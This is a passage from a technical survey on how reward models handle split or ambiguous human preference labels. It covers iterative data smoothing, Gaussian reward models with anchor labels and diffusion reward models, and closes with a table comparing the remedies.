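In the paper's experiments with neural networks, β, a step size unrelated to the penalty in DPO, was 0.7. Suppose a coin-flip pair still has a margin of 0 after the first epoch because opposing labels on similar pairs have cancelled. Its label falls from 1 to 0.65 and then, if the margin stays at 0, to 0.55, so the optimal margin drops to 0.6 and then 0.2. A clear pair that has reached a margin of 2 gets a label of 0.92 and an optimal margin of 2.4. The method therefore keeps a label closer to its original value if the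 model could already predict it from patterns shared with other pairs.

It has no such guide for a pair that shares nothing with others. The gap between the label and the prediction pushes the margin up and pulls the label down at the same time. If k is the speed of the margin divided by the speed of the label, the two meet where

m = k σ(−m).

For k = 1, 10 and 100, the final margin is 0.4, 1.6 and 3.4. It is finite, but it is the same for a coin flip as for a unanimous preference. (Zhu and colleagues state that the process can come to rest only at a margin of zero, but this requires conflicting labels on the pair.)

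When Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with iterative data smoothing on simulated labels for HH-RLHF, the held-out loss fell until it levelled off, instead of rising after an epoch or two. Larger reward models benefited more, which they think may be because the larger models' predictions made better labels. They also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, since a bad set of updated labels could harm the model. That step alone would limit how far the loss can rise, so the smoothed labels may not explain all of the improvement.

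### Models that output a distribution

A Bradley-Terry model has only the margin with which to express a split vote, so it gives a margin of zero both to a coin flip and to an evenly divided pair. A Gaussian reward model describes each answer by a bell curve of possible rewards, with a mean r and a standard deviation s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the role of σ here, then

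P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

In principle, two dull answers could have equal means and small standard deviations, while two controversial ones could have equal means and large standard deviations. With hard labels, the loss still has no finite optimum under this model, because training can push the predicted probability towards 1 by moving the means apart or shrinking the standard deviations.

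Pairwise choices also can't determine the scale of the rewards, as Fang and colleagues prove. If A and B have mean rewards of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, A has a 76% chance of winning. The chance is the same if the means are 10 and 0 and the standard deviations are 10.

Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two labels, called anchors, to single answers. Each records whether the answer's quality exceeds a fixed threshold, τ₁ or τ₂, so together they amount to a rating of bad, normal or good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ the corresponding values of Φ⁻¹. Then

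s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer whose score exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 16%, respectively, has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. One threshold would not be enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

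Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or from AI judges. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the plain Gaussian model and 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels. Using half of the anchor labels gave most of the gain. Under PPO, the policy trained with the plain Gaussian model quickly got worse, while the policies trained with the anchored models stayed stable.

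The anchors also give the model a strong judge's opinion of each answer, which could raise accuracy even if the standard deviations were useless. The gains were much smaller on people's votes in PPE-P. Compared with the soft-label Bradley-Terry model, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2% after training on MultiPref, but rose from 60.9% to 61.4% on HelpSteer3 and from 59.2% to 60.8% on PersonalLLM. Better evidence that the standard deviations are useful comes from best-of-N sampling, where subtracting a multiple of s from each answer's mean improved the gold score. This subtraction also steers the policy away from answers that some users love and others dislike.

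Zhang and colleagues fix the scale another way. Their model treats a difference in rewards below 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They train it on every annotator's graded choice, then test how well it separates pairs that sharply divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. On MultiPref, its AUROC was 0.62 (0.5 is chance), which is 0.16 higher than that of a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes, with accuracy unchanged at 66%. On HelpSteer2, the gain was 0.10. A model that predicted the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65 on that dataset, but its accuracy was about 2 points lower.

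An AUROC of 0.62 is closer to guessing than to reliable detection. The ties and graded choices seem to matter, because a Gaussian model trained only on which answer won reached an AUROC of only 0.55 and an accuracy of 53%. A trained model can flag divisive pairs that have a single label, which costs less than collecting several votes on every pair.

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent two groups of people who rate the same answer very differently. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) replace it with a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples of possible rewards and can produce several peaks. They found that its outputs had more peaks on answers that people disagreed about. Training on single pairwise labels, however, uses a fixed target margin of 1 between winner and loser, plus a Bradley-Terry loss. A single coin-flip label therefore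 gets the same target as a clear preference, and allowing several peaks doesn't add the information missing from the label.

### The remedies compared

The optimal margins below are for a coin-flip pair on its own. A network may learn a different margin if the pair shares features with other pairs.

| Remedy | Optimal margin for a coin-flip pair | Effect on clear pairs | Needs or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
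| Ordinary hard label | Infinite, in a random direction | Infinite optimum | One label per pair |
| Every vote kept | 0 after an even split, infinite if all agree | Matches the share of votes | Several votes per pair |
| Soft label of 0.5 for ties | 0 | None directly | A tie option; loses slight preferences |
| Rao-Kupper or Davidson model | 0 if recorded as a tie, otherwise infinite | Infinite optimum | A tie option |
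| Close pairs dropped | None; other pairs decide | None directly | Lost data; can leave large margins on new close pairs |
| Labels flipped by preference strength | Infinite | Corrects some wrong labels | Several reward models; can erase minority views |
| Labels softened by preference strength | The ensemble's average margin | Limited to the ensemble's average margin | Several reward models; keeps their errors |
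| Label smoothing, a = 0.1 | 2.2 | Limited to 2.2 | Underconfidence on clear pairs |
| Margin term or weight | Infinite | Faster growth | Ratings of strength |
| Learned thresholds | 0 for a tie, small for a slight preference | Infinite only for the strongest rating | Ratings of strength; a penalty on the thresholds |
| One epoch | Infinite, but training stops early | Also stops early | Possible underfitting |
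| Iterative data smoothing | Finite, set by the two speeds | Larger if other pairs support the label | Two step sizes to tune |
| Gaussian model with two anchors | Equal means after an even split | Separates quality from disagreement | Quality labels for single answers |
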